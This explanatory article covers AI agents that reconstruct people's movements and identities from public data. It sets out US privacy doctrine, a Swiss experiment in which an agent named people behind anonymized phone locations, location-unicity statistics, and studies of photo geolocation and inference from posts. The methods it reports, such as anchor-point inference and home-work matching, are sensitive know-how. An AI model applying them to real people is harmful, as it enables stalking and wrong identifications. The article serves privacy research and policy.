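# Using AI systems to reconstruct a person's movements from public data, and what the law allows

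## Public traces, movement histories and the rule that public places are not private

A public trace is a piece of information about where someone has been that anyone can see or obtain without breaking in, such as a social media post, a sports result, a staff page or a land register entry. Enough public traces together make a movement history, a dated record of the places a person has been. Detectives, journalists and stalkers have long compiled these histories by hand, and AI systems that search the web and read what they find can now do much of that work. US law has long held that what people expose in public is not private, and courts are now deciding how far that rule still applies when machines collect and combine the observations.

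Joan Tillery, an invented dental hygienist, has an ordinary set of public traces. Her employer's website lists her on the staff of its Mill Street branch. A running club's race results include her, with her age group and home town. She sometimes posts about the bus and her holidays, and a friend posts pictures of the choir they both sing in. Joan would probably not mind a stranger seeing any one of these.

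A stranger learns much more by reading them in date order. On Sunday 1 March Joan finishes a ten-kilometre race, and the results list her town. On Tuesday 3 March she complains that the 7:10 bus is late again, under a photograph that shows the name of the stop. On Wednesday 11 March the friend's picture shows her in a church hall at eight in the evening, and a similar picture follows a week later. On 20 March the employer updates its page to list her working days as Monday to Thursday. On Saturday 28 March she posts from an airport that she will be away for ten days. A reader now knows several things that Joan did not publish: where she works and on which days, roughly which streets she lives in, where she spends Wednesday evenings, and that her home may be empty until 7 April.

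This effect is called aggregation. Many separate observations, when combined, reveal what none reveals alone. Home and work matter most. They are Joan's anchor points, the places a person returns to regularly, and they make a movement history distinctive. Some of the conclusions may also be wrong, since the bus stop could be near a sister's flat and the runner could be another Joan Tillery.

### Five routes into "public data"

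Joan wrote the posts about the bus and the airport herself, and she can delete them, though copies may survive. Other people published the race results, the staff page and the choir pictures, perhaps some of them without her knowledge. Public registers, which officials must by law keep open, may include the deed to her house or a court case. Cameras record her even if nobody has taken an interest in her. A license plate reader, for example, stores the plate, place and time of every passing vehicle in a searchable database. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, may hold her phone's locations, gathered through apps and advertising.

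People use "public data" loosely for all of this. The phrase fits a post on an open account, but not a purchased file of phone locations, which the people in it never chose to make public and few members of the public will ever see. It only partly fits a police camera database, which records people on open streets but which ordinary people usually cannot search.

American law treats these sources differently as well. A public post comes closest to what judges mean by knowing exposure, while access to a register depends on the statute that opened it. Data brokers face relatively few rules. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy organization, wrote in April that federal privacy laws generally regulate neither the commercial aggregation of personal data nor its sale to government agencies, and that the laws that do apply cover only certain sectors or types of information.

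### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as web search, reads the results and continues until the task is done. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, gives in-depth research as one example of the complex tasks that agents can carry out autonomously. An agent asked about a person first breaks the question into smaller ones. It then searches, opens the pages that look useful and picks out names, dates and places. It compares these details to check, for example, whether the runner's age fits the hygienist's and whether the church hall is in the same town as the bus stop. Each answer suggests further searches, and the agent repeats the process until it can reply or has run out of leads.

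A patient person could take every one of these steps with an ordinary browser. The agent saves the analyst hours of work, much of it spent on pages that turn out to concern somebody else. The time required has given most people some protection, because few are interesting enough to justify it. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar observation about police work in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations, when it repeated an earlier remark that following a suspect for any length of time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Du and colleagues expect the same saving to help attackers, who could use a model to infer personal details from public posts at a scale and speed that manual work does not allow.

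Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two things a model can do with such material. In "indirect attribute inference" it deduces something that no page states, such as a location from an apparently anonymous photograph. In "direct attribute aggregation" it finds facts that are already online but dispersed. Their example of aggregation uses ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the model searches and reads at length before answering. It found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names matter because websites use them in security questions for recovering passwords. The example is a single redacted query, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

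Researchers had done little work on the problem by then. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92 percent concerned either models that memorize their training data or cryptographic protection against leaked chats. Aggregation, inference and leaks through agents together accounted for less than 8 percent.

### *Katz* and the two statements about exposure

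The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Government conduct legally counts as a search when it invades a reasonable expectation of privacy or intrudes on property. For a search to be reasonable, police usually need a warrant from a judge. The amendment does not limit police conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure, so most disputes about surveillance begin with whether a search took place.

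The privacy half of that definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents believed that Katz was passing on betting information by telephone from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. Without a warrant, they attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. An appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stewart's opinion said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even at home or in an office, but may protect what he "seeks to preserve as private", even in a place open to the public. Lawyers still set these two statements against each other.

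The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so Katz was as visible inside it as he would have been on the pavement. Stewart replied that Katz had meant to shut out "the uninvited ear," not to avoid being seen. On this reasoning, a person can expose one thing about himself without exposing everything a device could pick up in the same spot. The agents had listened only for brief periods and only to Katz, and the Court accepted that a judge could have authorized what they did. But the agents had set those limits themselves, and the Court required a judge to set them beforehand.

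Justice Harlan concurred and added the test that courts later adopted. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. He wrote that objects someone leaves in plain view of outsiders are not protected, and neither are conversations in the open that others can overhear.

Stewart's first statement and Harlan's examples support a broader rule that people have no legal claim to privacy in what they expose to view in public. This rule can be called the public-observation doctrine. The Court relied on it in 1983, in a case where police had followed a car along public roads with the help of a radio beeper.

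Joan's post about the bus clearly falls under that rule. It is less clear whether her movement history does. A prosecutor would argue that she knowingly exposed every item in it, and that sorting facts by date does not make them private. Joan's lawyer would cite the glass booth and argue that she exposed a late bus and a choir practice, but never her weekly routine. Each could quote a sentence from *Katz*, but the case cannot settle the argument because the agents recorded a few telephone calls and had no scattered observations to combine.

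### The third-party doctrine

To get services, Joan gives companies much of the information that could reveal her location, and it never appears in public. Under the third-party doctrine, information that a person voluntarily gives to a business loses its Fourth Amendment protection, so the police can obtain it without a search warrant. Two decisions from the 1970s established the rule.

The first began in January 1973, when firefighters and sheriff's officials found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a burning Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Treasury agents then served subpoenas on the presidents of his two banks, demanding all records of his accounts. A subpoena, unlike a search warrant, does not need a judge's approval in advance. The banks produced checks, deposit slips and statements without telling Miller, and prosecutors used copies of the checks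 at his trial.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. The Court reasoned that they were the banks' own business records, and that Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information, which employees saw in the ordinary course of their work. Justice Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if he revealed it in confidence and for a limited purpose. The Court reached the same conclusion even though a federal statute required banks to keep such records.

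The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the reasoning to telephones. Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its offices. The device records the numbers dialed from a line but no speech, and that same day it recorded a call from Smith's home to the victim. The Court held, five to three, that using the device was not a search. The majority doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, because callers know that they must give the numbers to the company and that the company can record them. It added that even if Smith did expect secrecy, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily turn over to third parties.

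In *Smith*, the defendant conceded that he could have claimed no privacy in a number he had read out to a human operator. The majority saw no reason for a different result merely because the phone company had replaced its operators with switching equipment. A government lawyer could borrow that argument for AI agents, but it fits them imperfectly. The switching equipment replaced the employee who received the information, whereas an agent replaces the investigator who looks for it, and nobody in *Smith* asked whether a drop in the cost of searching matters.

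The dissenters' objections remain persuasive. Justice Stewart, who wrote the *Katz* opinion, thought that a list of dialed numbers could show whom and where a person called, and so reveal the most intimate details of a life. He was making an argument from aggregation, about paper lists and landlines. Justice Marshall attacked the idea that callers accept the risk of disclosure. He wrote that people who need a telephone have no realistic way to refuse that risk, and that telling a company something for one purpose is not telling the world: "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all." He also saw that the government could shrink the amendment's protection by announcing that it would listen, since everyone would then have accepted the risk.

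Congress and the Supreme Court have since limited the doctrine. EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act* describes the 1978 statute of that name as essentially a reaction to *Miller*. The act generally requires federal agencies to give bank customers notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses their records. In 2018, and again in *Chatrie* in June 2026, the Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone-location records, partly because they reveal so much and partly because people who carry a phone do not share them in any ordinary sense. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither decision settled whether the government may buy such data from brokers.

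### Government and private observers

All of these cases concern the police, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court called the amendment "wholly inapplicable" to a search by a private individual, even an unreasonable one, unless that person acts as an agent of the government or an official takes part in the search or knows of it. Andersen's *Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons* (1989) traces this principle to the much older *Burdeau v. McDowell*, in which the Court applied it to private searches that were plainly illegal.

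Suppose a former partner asks a chatbot where Joan spends her Wednesday evenings. If he is acting on his own, the Fourth Amendment does not apply to him and he needs no warrant. Other laws may restrain him, such as state privacy law or statutes against stalking and harassment. In *Katz*, Stewart wrote that protecting a person's right to be let alone by other people is left largely to the law of the individual states. A detective who asks the same question is bound by the Fourth Amendment, but he may not need a warrant either under the public-observation doctrine. If the detective gets the former partner to ask for him, the partner may become the government's agent, and the amendment would then apply to the partner too.

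The former partner's own questions leave a record with the company that runs the chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, a May 2026 briefing for Congress, says that when police ask an AI company for a user's chat history, the user's constitutional protection may depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine.

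## An experiment that put names to anonymous phone locations

Joan's former partner knew her name and wanted to find out where she goes. Someone who buys phone locations from a data broker already has a detailed movement history but doesn't know whose it is, because the file lists coordinates and times under a device code. Linking data without names to a named person is called re-identification.

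Brokers routinely sell phone location files as anonymous. A skilled analyst can often work out who a phone belongs to, but rarely has reason to spend hours doing so. Statisticians call this protection de facto anonymity. European law applies a similar test, based on whether identification is reasonably likely.

In June 2026, a research team funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation reported an experiment on how much of this protection is left. The team gave an AI agent three weeks of simulated phone locations for each of 43 consenting participants in Switzerland and let it consult only public sources. The agent correctly named 18 participants. It worked without human help, and an attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average.

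### From coordinates to a name

The team generated location points at and around each participant's real home and workplace, using a real broker file as a rough model, rather than collecting them from participants' phones. The agent was a general-purpose product that programmers use to write and run software. The team did not need a special surveillance tool, although setting up the procedure still took some technical skill.

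In the first of the procedure's three phases, the agent looks for two anchor points, home and work. Timestamps make this fairly easy, because most people sleep in one place and work in another. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) used the same pattern in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, a study of the phone records of 100,000 people in Japan. They treated the map cell where a phone appeared most often at night as its owner's home, and the cell where it appeared most often during office hours as the workplace.

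Next, the Swiss team's agent attaches a street address to each anchor point. It then searches the open web for people with a public connection to the home address and checks whether each one is also connected to the workplace.

Suppose Joan's phone were in such a file. Its recorded locations would cluster on a residential street at night and at the Mill Street dental practice from Monday to Thursday. A directory lists a J. Tillery on that street, and the practice's website lists a Joan Tillery on its staff. With both entries, the agent can link her name to the device code and therefore to every other place recorded under it.

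The team also built in checks that stop a run when the evidence is weak. For example, the address of an apartment building cannot show which resident carries the phone. If no public source connects the candidate with the workplace, only the home address supports the name. The agent may then report a household instead of a person, or end the run without naming anyone. Without these checks, it could always name the most likely resident, and readers could not tell a confirmed name from a guess.

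The team did not publish its prompts or code. It also withheld the simulated traces because they are precise enough to identify the participants.

### Eighteen right names and one wrong one

Based on the information in public sources, the team classified 25 of the 43 participants as identifiable, two as traceable only to a household, and 16 as neither.

| What public sources allowed | Agent named a person | Agent named a household | Agent named nobody | Total |
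|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Identifying the household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agent therefore named 72 percent of the people it could have named, a measure of how well it used the available information. It named 42 percent of all participants, which is closer to the risk a participant faced by being in the file.

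In two of the five cases where the agent could have named someone but didn't, it had found the right name and rejected it, either because it could not confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a building with several dwellings. A less careful user could loosen these checks and get those names too, but would probably also get more wrong ones.

The checks worked in 14 of the 16 cases where no identification was possible. In one of the other two, the agent matched the wrong person's name to the home address. In the second, it inferred the wrong house number from the coordinates and so reported the wrong household.

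Participants with a larger online presence were easier to identify, especially those listed in a public residential directory. How easily someone could identify Joan would therefore depend partly on choices she made long before anyone bought her phone's locations, and partly on what her employer publishes.

All 43 attempts cost about $96, or a little over $5 for each correct name. The team ran four at a time and finished within a day. At that rate, trying to name every phone in a broker's file of a million devices would cost more than $2 million, but trying to name the few dozen phones that spend their days at one clinic or newspaper would cost roughly $100 or less. The team did not test whether the public directories, which limit automated access, would allow many more searches.

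The result is hard to apply to real location files because the traces were simulated. Real phone locations are often less precise, which would make exact addresses harder to find. The simulation built its points around home and work alone, but real traces also include gyms, clubs and friends' homes, which an agent could compare with membership lists and event pages. The sources were also Swiss, and one check uses an official register that shows how many dwellings a building contains. In a country without such a register, the agent would need a cruder check.

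The team ran each case only once, so a second attempt might not produce the same 18 names. The result also depends on the model versions used, because their safety filters restrict some privacy-sensitive requests. The 72 percent rate is based on only 25 identifiable people, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 51 to 88 percent.

No human analyst attempted the same task, so the experiment cannot show how much labor the agent saved. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with professional investigators on a different task. The agents researched known volunteers, who had consented, and answered intrusive questions about their families, relationships and locations. They matched the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost. This result makes a large saving plausible in the Swiss case but does not measure it, because the agent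 there started from a set of coordinates rather than a known person.

### Why the same idea failed in 2007

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried to put names to movement histories with much simpler tools. He lent GPS receivers to Microsoft employees and their adult relatives, who kept them in their cars for at least two weeks. He wrote four programs to guess where each of 172 drivers lived. The most accurate used the last stop of each day, and its guess was within 61 meters of the driver's home in half the cases. Krumm looked up the guessed locations in a free online phone book and compared the names it returned with the real ones. His best programs correctly named nine drivers, about 5 percent.

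Much of the error arose after a program had found roughly the right spot, when mapping software turned the coordinates into an address. The software estimated house numbers from the street's corners and didn't account for wide lots or gaps in the numbering. The best of the four programs led to the correct address for only 22 of the 172 drivers.

The phone book was another obstacle. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, he found only 33 percent of the drivers listed. The phone book did not contain 43 percent of the addresses, and it gave somebody else's name for another 11 percent. The remaining 13 percent were in buildings with several units. Even a program that located every home perfectly would therefore have named only a third of the drivers. Krumm expected both obstacles to shrink, because better maps and directories have many harmless uses.

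The Swiss team likewise blames the mapping software and directories of the time for Krumm's low success rate. Krumm's programs consulted a single phone book and accepted the nearest entry. An agent can also read an employer's website, a register or a social media profile, notice that two of them concern the same person, and use the workplace to choose between several names at one address. Because an agent can work with ordinary prose, it may not need location data at all to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), agents identified pseudonymous forum users from their profiles and posts.

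The Swiss team compares its 72 percent with Krumm's 5 percent, but the two figures are percentages of different groups. Krumm's is a share of all his drivers, including those not listed in any directory, and the equivalent Swiss figure is 42 percent. Among the third of his drivers whom the phone book could have revealed, about 57 people, Krumm identified nine, or 16 percent, compared with 72 percent for the agent.

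The improvement is large by either measure, though some of it may come from easier data. The Swiss points lay at and around the participants' true addresses, while Krumm's drivers sometimes parked down the street or drove into a garage where the receiver lost its signal.

### Why two addresses are enough

Imagine a city of 1,000,000 people. A trace shows that its owner lives on a block with 200 residents and works at a company with 500 employees. Neither fact narrows the search to one person. But if homes and jobs had nothing to do with each other, any given resident would have a chance of 500 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000, of working at that company. The expected number of people who live on the block and also work there is therefore:

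200 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

The block and the company each have too many people for either alone to identify someone. By chance, we would expect an average of only 0.1 people to both live on the block and work at the company. The trace shows that at least one person does, and there is probably no other.

In a real city, homes and jobs are connected because people look for work near home, move closer to their jobs, and marry colleagues. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, checked how much difference this makes, using 2004 US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers in 42 states. For each worker, they counted the anonymity set, the group of people who share both that worker's home area and work area. When they used census blocks, which in towns are usually ordinary city blocks, the median size was 1, so at least half of the workers shared their combination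 of home and work blocks with nobody.

People are harder to single out when the areas are larger. The median number of people sharing the same home and work areas rose to 21 with census tracts, which are roughly comparable to ZIP codes, and to 34,980 with counties. The tract figure shows how strongly homes and jobs are connected. An average tract is home to about 1,600 workers, and the tract with the most jobs, in Los Angeles County, employs 166,680. The calculation used for the imaginary city would predict fewer than three people sharing even that pair of tracts, and far fewer sharing a typical pair. Working near home therefore makes people much harder to single out by ZIP code, but doesn't protect most of them enough at the block level.

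People who live and work in the same tract share that pair of locations with more people, but 94 percent of the workers lived and worked in different tracts. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau had released an artificial version of its records, designed to preserve the real pattern of homes and workplaces. Golle and Partridge repeated their analysis on three such versions and got nearly identical results.

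The Japanese phone records show the same pattern. Mishra and colleagues found that home and work cells alone singled out about 68 percent of the 100,000 people. Adding each person's most visited place besides home and work raised the share to 91 percent, and adding one more raised it to 98 percent. For Joan, one of these added places could be the church hall on Wednesday evenings.

The publisher of those records had tried to protect people by replacing real coordinates and dates with relative ones. Mishra and colleagues recovered both. They compared the density of phone activity with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found that the records came from Nagoya. Then they matched the unusual days off with the calendar of public holidays, which showed that the records began on 15 September 2019. One strangely quiet Saturday was the day Typhoon Hagibis made landfall. For ethical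 reasons, they did not try to identify anyone.

### Four points in a crowd of millions

An observer who doesn't know where a person lives or works may still be able to identify that person's trace from a few points, each a place and a time. Researchers measure this risk with unicity, the share of people whose trace is the only one in a dataset that contains a given number of randomly chosen points. De Montjoye and colleagues made the measure well known in 2013, when they found that four points singled out 95 percent of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

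Critics attributed the high figure to the small size of the datasets. They argued that more people would share the same points in a larger dataset, and one estimate put unicity at about 1 percent in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on three months of phone records from a million people. Each record gave only the hour and the antenna, which covered about a square kilometer. They measured unicity in samples of increasing size. With three known points, it fell from 98 percent among 100,000 people to 93 percent among the full million. With four points, it was 98 percent among the full million.

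Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested the critics' method. Given a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30 percent would be unique among a million, but the true figure was about 70 percent. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person in the data, and they proved that this assumption always yields the lowest possible estimate.

The researchers had to extrapolate to larger populations, so they built a statistical model based on when people use their phones, how often they return to favorite places, how many records they leave and where the antennas are. The model predicts that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million.

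Because the model could be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound that does not depend on it. Unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the fall measured near one million people must stay below the true curve. At 60 million people, this line gives a unicity of 22 percent for four points and 87 percent for five. The bound assumes that people's traces are largely independent of one another. The range from 22 to 93 percent is wide, but even its lower end is far above the 1 percent that the critics had estimated for a smaller dataset.

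Someone with a unique trace is still anonymous until somebody matches it to information with a name attached. Wang, Gao and colleagues showed how hard this can be in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*. They obtained a week of phone-network traces from more than two million people in Shanghai, along with location records for some of the same people from a social network and a review service. Seven existing matching methods all scored below 20 percent on a scale that gives full credit for ranking the right trace first and partial credit for ranking it close behind. The different sources often had different places and times for the same person. Their records were also sparse, with users who publicly checked in on the social network that week doing so fewer than two times on average.

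The Swiss team's agent avoids much of this difficulty because it does not have to match one moment with another. A staff page or directory entry stays accurate for months or years, so the agent can compare it with three weeks of someone's routine no matter when it was written. Public information without times can therefore be more useful than a handful of dated posts for identifying the person behind a trace.

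Blurring the coordinates before release can protect people, but only if the blurring is severe. Krumm had to delete everything within two kilometers of a driver's home before his best program stopped finding addresses. Random noise had nearly the same effect only when its typical size reached five kilometers. In the Japanese records, Mishra and colleagues applied a well-regarded form of noise at a radius of one kilometer and could still recognize Nagoya. Blurring fails partly because people return home repeatedly, and the many blurred points still cluster there.

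The Swiss team recommends methods with formal guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from the released data. Mishra and colleagues tested two such methods and found that settings strong enough to protect people distorted the data too much for useful analysis. A data broker has little reason to use these methods if its customers pay for detail.

### Wrong names in a larger file

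The agent gave 19 names, of which 18 were right. Its precision, the share of given names that are correct, was 95 percent. Precision also depends on how many of the people in the file are identifiable, and in this experiment more than half were. It could be much lower in a larger file, even if the agent worked just as well.

Take a file of 1,000 traces in which only 100 people are identifiable. The agent names 72 percent of those 100, which gives 72 right names. Public sources are not enough to identify the other 900, but in the experiment the agent gave a wrong name in one of 16 such cases. At that rate it would produce about 56 wrong names:

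- right names: 100 × 18/25 = 72
- wrong names: 900 × 1/16 ≈ 56
- precision: 72 ÷ (72 + 56) ≈ 56 percent

For every person the agent can identify, there are now nine it cannot, so it has many more chances to give a wrong name, even though it is no more likely to do so for each of them. If fewer than about 8 percent of the people in a file were identifiable, the wrong names would outnumber the right ones.

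The error rate in this calculation comes from one error in 16, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval). For the 900 unidentifiable people, that range gives from one or two wrong names to about 270, and a precision between 98 and 21 percent. Counting the wrong household as an error too would double the observed rate. The calculation shows why the 95 percent figure cannot be applied to a broker's file, but not what the figure would be there.

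Small tests can also mislead because success rates fall as the pool of candidates grows and more people resemble the one sought. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for this decline. By that formula, a method that is right 99 percent of the time among 100 candidates and 80 percent of the time among 1,000 would be right only about 21 percent of the time among 10,000. Some techniques hold up much better than others, and identification from location traces has worked in large populations. The effect should also be weaker for the Swiss team's agent than for a laboratory test with a short list of suspects, because the agent had the whole open web to search from the start.

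How much harm a wrong name does depends on who receives it. A stalker who already knows his victim can probably tell whether the agent has found the right phone. An analyst who receives 128 names and doesn't know the people cannot tell which 56 are wrong. Krumm noticed this difficulty in 2007 and suggested that better programs could estimate their own uncertainty, as the Swiss team's checks try to do. When the checks fail, the agent links the movements to the wrong person, who may never have been in the file. If Joan had recently moved and the directory still listed the previous tenant, the agent might attribute her phone's whole movement history to him, including the Wednesday evenings at the church hall.

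## Finding where people live and go from their posts, photographs and names

The Swiss team's agent started with a set of places and looked for the person who visited them, but many searches start with information about a person and look for the places. Joan's former partner has her name, a stranger may have only one of her photographs, and someone she argued with on a forum may have only a username. Language models can help all of them by recognizing where someone took a picture, noticing hints about location in ordinary writing, and collecting facts about a person from many websites. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, but most tests produce a single location or a profile, which is much less than a movement history.

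### What a model reads in a photograph

Suppose Joan posts a picture of her new bicycle outside her house without naming the town. Her phone may have stored coordinates in the file's metadata, which she can remove, but the picture still shows a street. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the metadata of test photographs. OpenAI's o3 model named the right city for 27 percent of them, the same share as before the change.

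In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 596 cases in which one of three AI models had placed a photograph of a home or its surroundings in the right metropolitan area. They sorted the visual clues behind the answers into 102 kinds. Architecture, the general look of a region, vegetation and lighting were among the most common. The models also often used license plate designs, the wording of street and traffic signs, and trash collection equipment.

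Few of these clues identify a place alone, but aggregating those in a single image can narrow the search. The style of Joan's house might be common to half the country, the trees on her street might rule out the colder parts, and a license plate might identify the state. The color of the trash bins could narrow the search to a few towns. Luo and colleagues found some evidence that working through the clues matters. When they had models list the clues before answering, the share of precise locations rose by about 5 percentage points on photographs for which the models had already given an address.

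A model without search can compare a picture only with what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that also searches the web. It first rates how difficult the picture is, giving most weight to landmarks and then to readable text. For a difficult picture, it can crop out the most informative part and submit the image itself to search engines, which return similar pictures. The agent then opens the pages they appear on, looks for place names in the captions, and prefers a location that several pages support.

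### How close the guesses come

In April 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, many users tested whether the model could work out where ordinary photographs were taken. The model could zoom in on details and search the web as it reasoned. The users' results don't show how often it succeeded, because people are more likely to share a startling success than a failure.

Luo and colleagues measured the success rate of 13 models on 500 photographs that the researchers took with iPhones in six Californian cities. The photographs included streets, homes and staged selfies. For comparison, the researchers used an online work platform to recruit 268 people with little or no experience of locating photographs. The table shows the results for those people and five of the models, with one guess per photograph.

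| Who guessed | Photographs answered | Mean error | Median error | Share of all photographs placed within 564 meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 140 km | 37 km | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 15 km | 4.6 km | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11 km | 4.4 km | 17% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 14 km | 5.5 km | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 167 km | 31 km | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 2 km | 0.4 km | 6% |

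The error distances cover only the photographs that received a usable answer, so GPT-4o appears to be the most accurate model even though it gave no usable answer for 87 percent of the photographs. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts every photograph. Its threshold comes from California's privacy law, which treats location data as sensitive when it places a person within 1,850 feet (564 meters). By this measure, the best model did about three times as well as the non-experts, but no professional investigators took part.

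A circle with a radius of 564 meters covers one square kilometer, which in a suburb can easily contain a thousand homes, so even the successful guesses usually don't identify an address. How much they help depends on what the searcher already knows. From guesses with a median error of 4 or 5 kilometers, a stranger would learn which city Joan lives in, but her former partner would learn nothing new.

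The models had the most trouble placing the photographs that reveal most about a person's home. On average, they placed pictures of a home or its immediate surroundings within 564 meters about 11 percentage points less often than pictures of an identifiable person elsewhere. The rate was almost 3 points lower still when the picture showed both a person and a home. Luo and colleagues also tested images in which the revealing detail appeared only as a reflection, for example in a car door. They had in mind a Japanese pop singer whose stalker reportedly found her home from reflections in her eyes. The models placed only about 4 percent of these images within 564 meters.

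Web search improved the results only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested o3 with and without their agent on 1,000 photographs from Flickr. With the agent, o3 identified the right city for 63 percent of the easy pictures, up from 58 percent, and for 12 percent of the 349 they classed as difficult, up from 10 percent.

The agent also guessed much more often than o3 alone. On the difficult pictures, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 46 to 23 percent, while the share with the right country rose only from 36 to 40 percent. The agent named a country for about 80 more pictures but got only 16 more right. By subtraction, the number of wrong countries doubled from about 65 to about 130. Someone who saw only the answers would find the agent more helpful, although a smaller share of the countries it named were right.

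On moderately difficult pictures, adding only image search reduced the share of correct country guesses from 60 to 51 percent, because the search engines returned places that looked similar but were unrelated to the photograph. Decoration can also mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues mention a rural American house with British-style ornaments, which can lead a model to guess Europe.

Joan has few good ways to protect the bicycle picture. When Luo and colleagues blurred the most telling details in their test images, other clues remained. Zhang and colleagues had much more success printing a notice across the image to prohibit geolocation. With the notice, o3 answered "unknown" 94 percent of the time, up from 33 percent. But the notice spoils the picture, and it protects Joan only from models that comply with it.

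### Places in ordinary writing

People also reveal where they live when they write about something else. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne because drivers there are known for this maneuver.

"Beyond Memorization" led to much of the later research. The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labeled eight personal attributes by hand, including age, income and location (usually a place such as a city). They then gave nine language models the comments without the forum names. GPT-4 did best, and its first answer matched the label in 85.5 percent of cases overall and 86 percent for location.

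The researchers took about 112 hours to do the labeling, which included rating how difficult and how certain each label was. They estimate that GPT-4 did the same work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times faster, which would be about half an hour. A professional investigator with a single target might work faster than the researchers did, but could hardly match the model's speed across hundreds of accounts.

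Staab and colleagues did not ask the Reddit users where they lived, so the 86 percent figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. It covers only the 232 profiles for which the readers could assign a location with reasonable certainty. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the readers about location for roughly 200 of the 520 profiles.

Removing place names offered only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, dates, organizations and similar details, and GPT-4 still got 55 percent of the locations right. The tool worked best when the writer had stated a fact outright, and much less well against indirect clues such as local slang, which it does not recognize as personal information.

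### Clues spread over many posts

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could narrow a person's location from a city towards an address by combining their posts. Publishing real people's addresses would have harmed them, so the researchers studied how private details tend to slip out in 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote, then invented 50 people. Each had ten posts with pictures and a hidden profile of 28 attributes, including a home address and a daily routine. Across all 50 people, the posts exposed 781 attributes, and 63 percent of those required clues from more than one post.

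The researchers wanted a score that would separate a vague answer from an exact one. For each exposed attribute, they multiplied a value *g* between 0 and 1, for how specific the correct answer was, by a value *s* from 1 to 5, for how sensitive the information was. They then divided the total by the highest possible total:

exposure score = Σ(*g* × *s*) ÷ Σ*s*

Suppose Joan's posts expose her home address, with a sensitivity of 4, and her choir singing, with a sensitivity of 1. An agent identifies the choir singing exactly but finds only the town she lives in, which earns half credit. The score is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6, or 60 percent. A simple count that accepted the town as correct would have given 100 percent.

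Peng and colleagues' agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary agent with the same search and map tools and 0.22 for a model that read only the text. The gap between the two agents was widest for attributes that required several posts, where they scored 0.56 and 0.39.

The better agent kept a list of unconfirmed guesses and returned to them when it found something new. One picture showed the name of a housing estate, but several cities had estates with that name, so the agent left the location open. A later picture contained a district name and a notice about property-management fees. The district pointed to one city, and public photographs of the estate there resembled the earlier picture. The fee notice suggested that the person lived on the estate rather than just visiting it. The ordinary agent could notice the same clues but failed to connect them.

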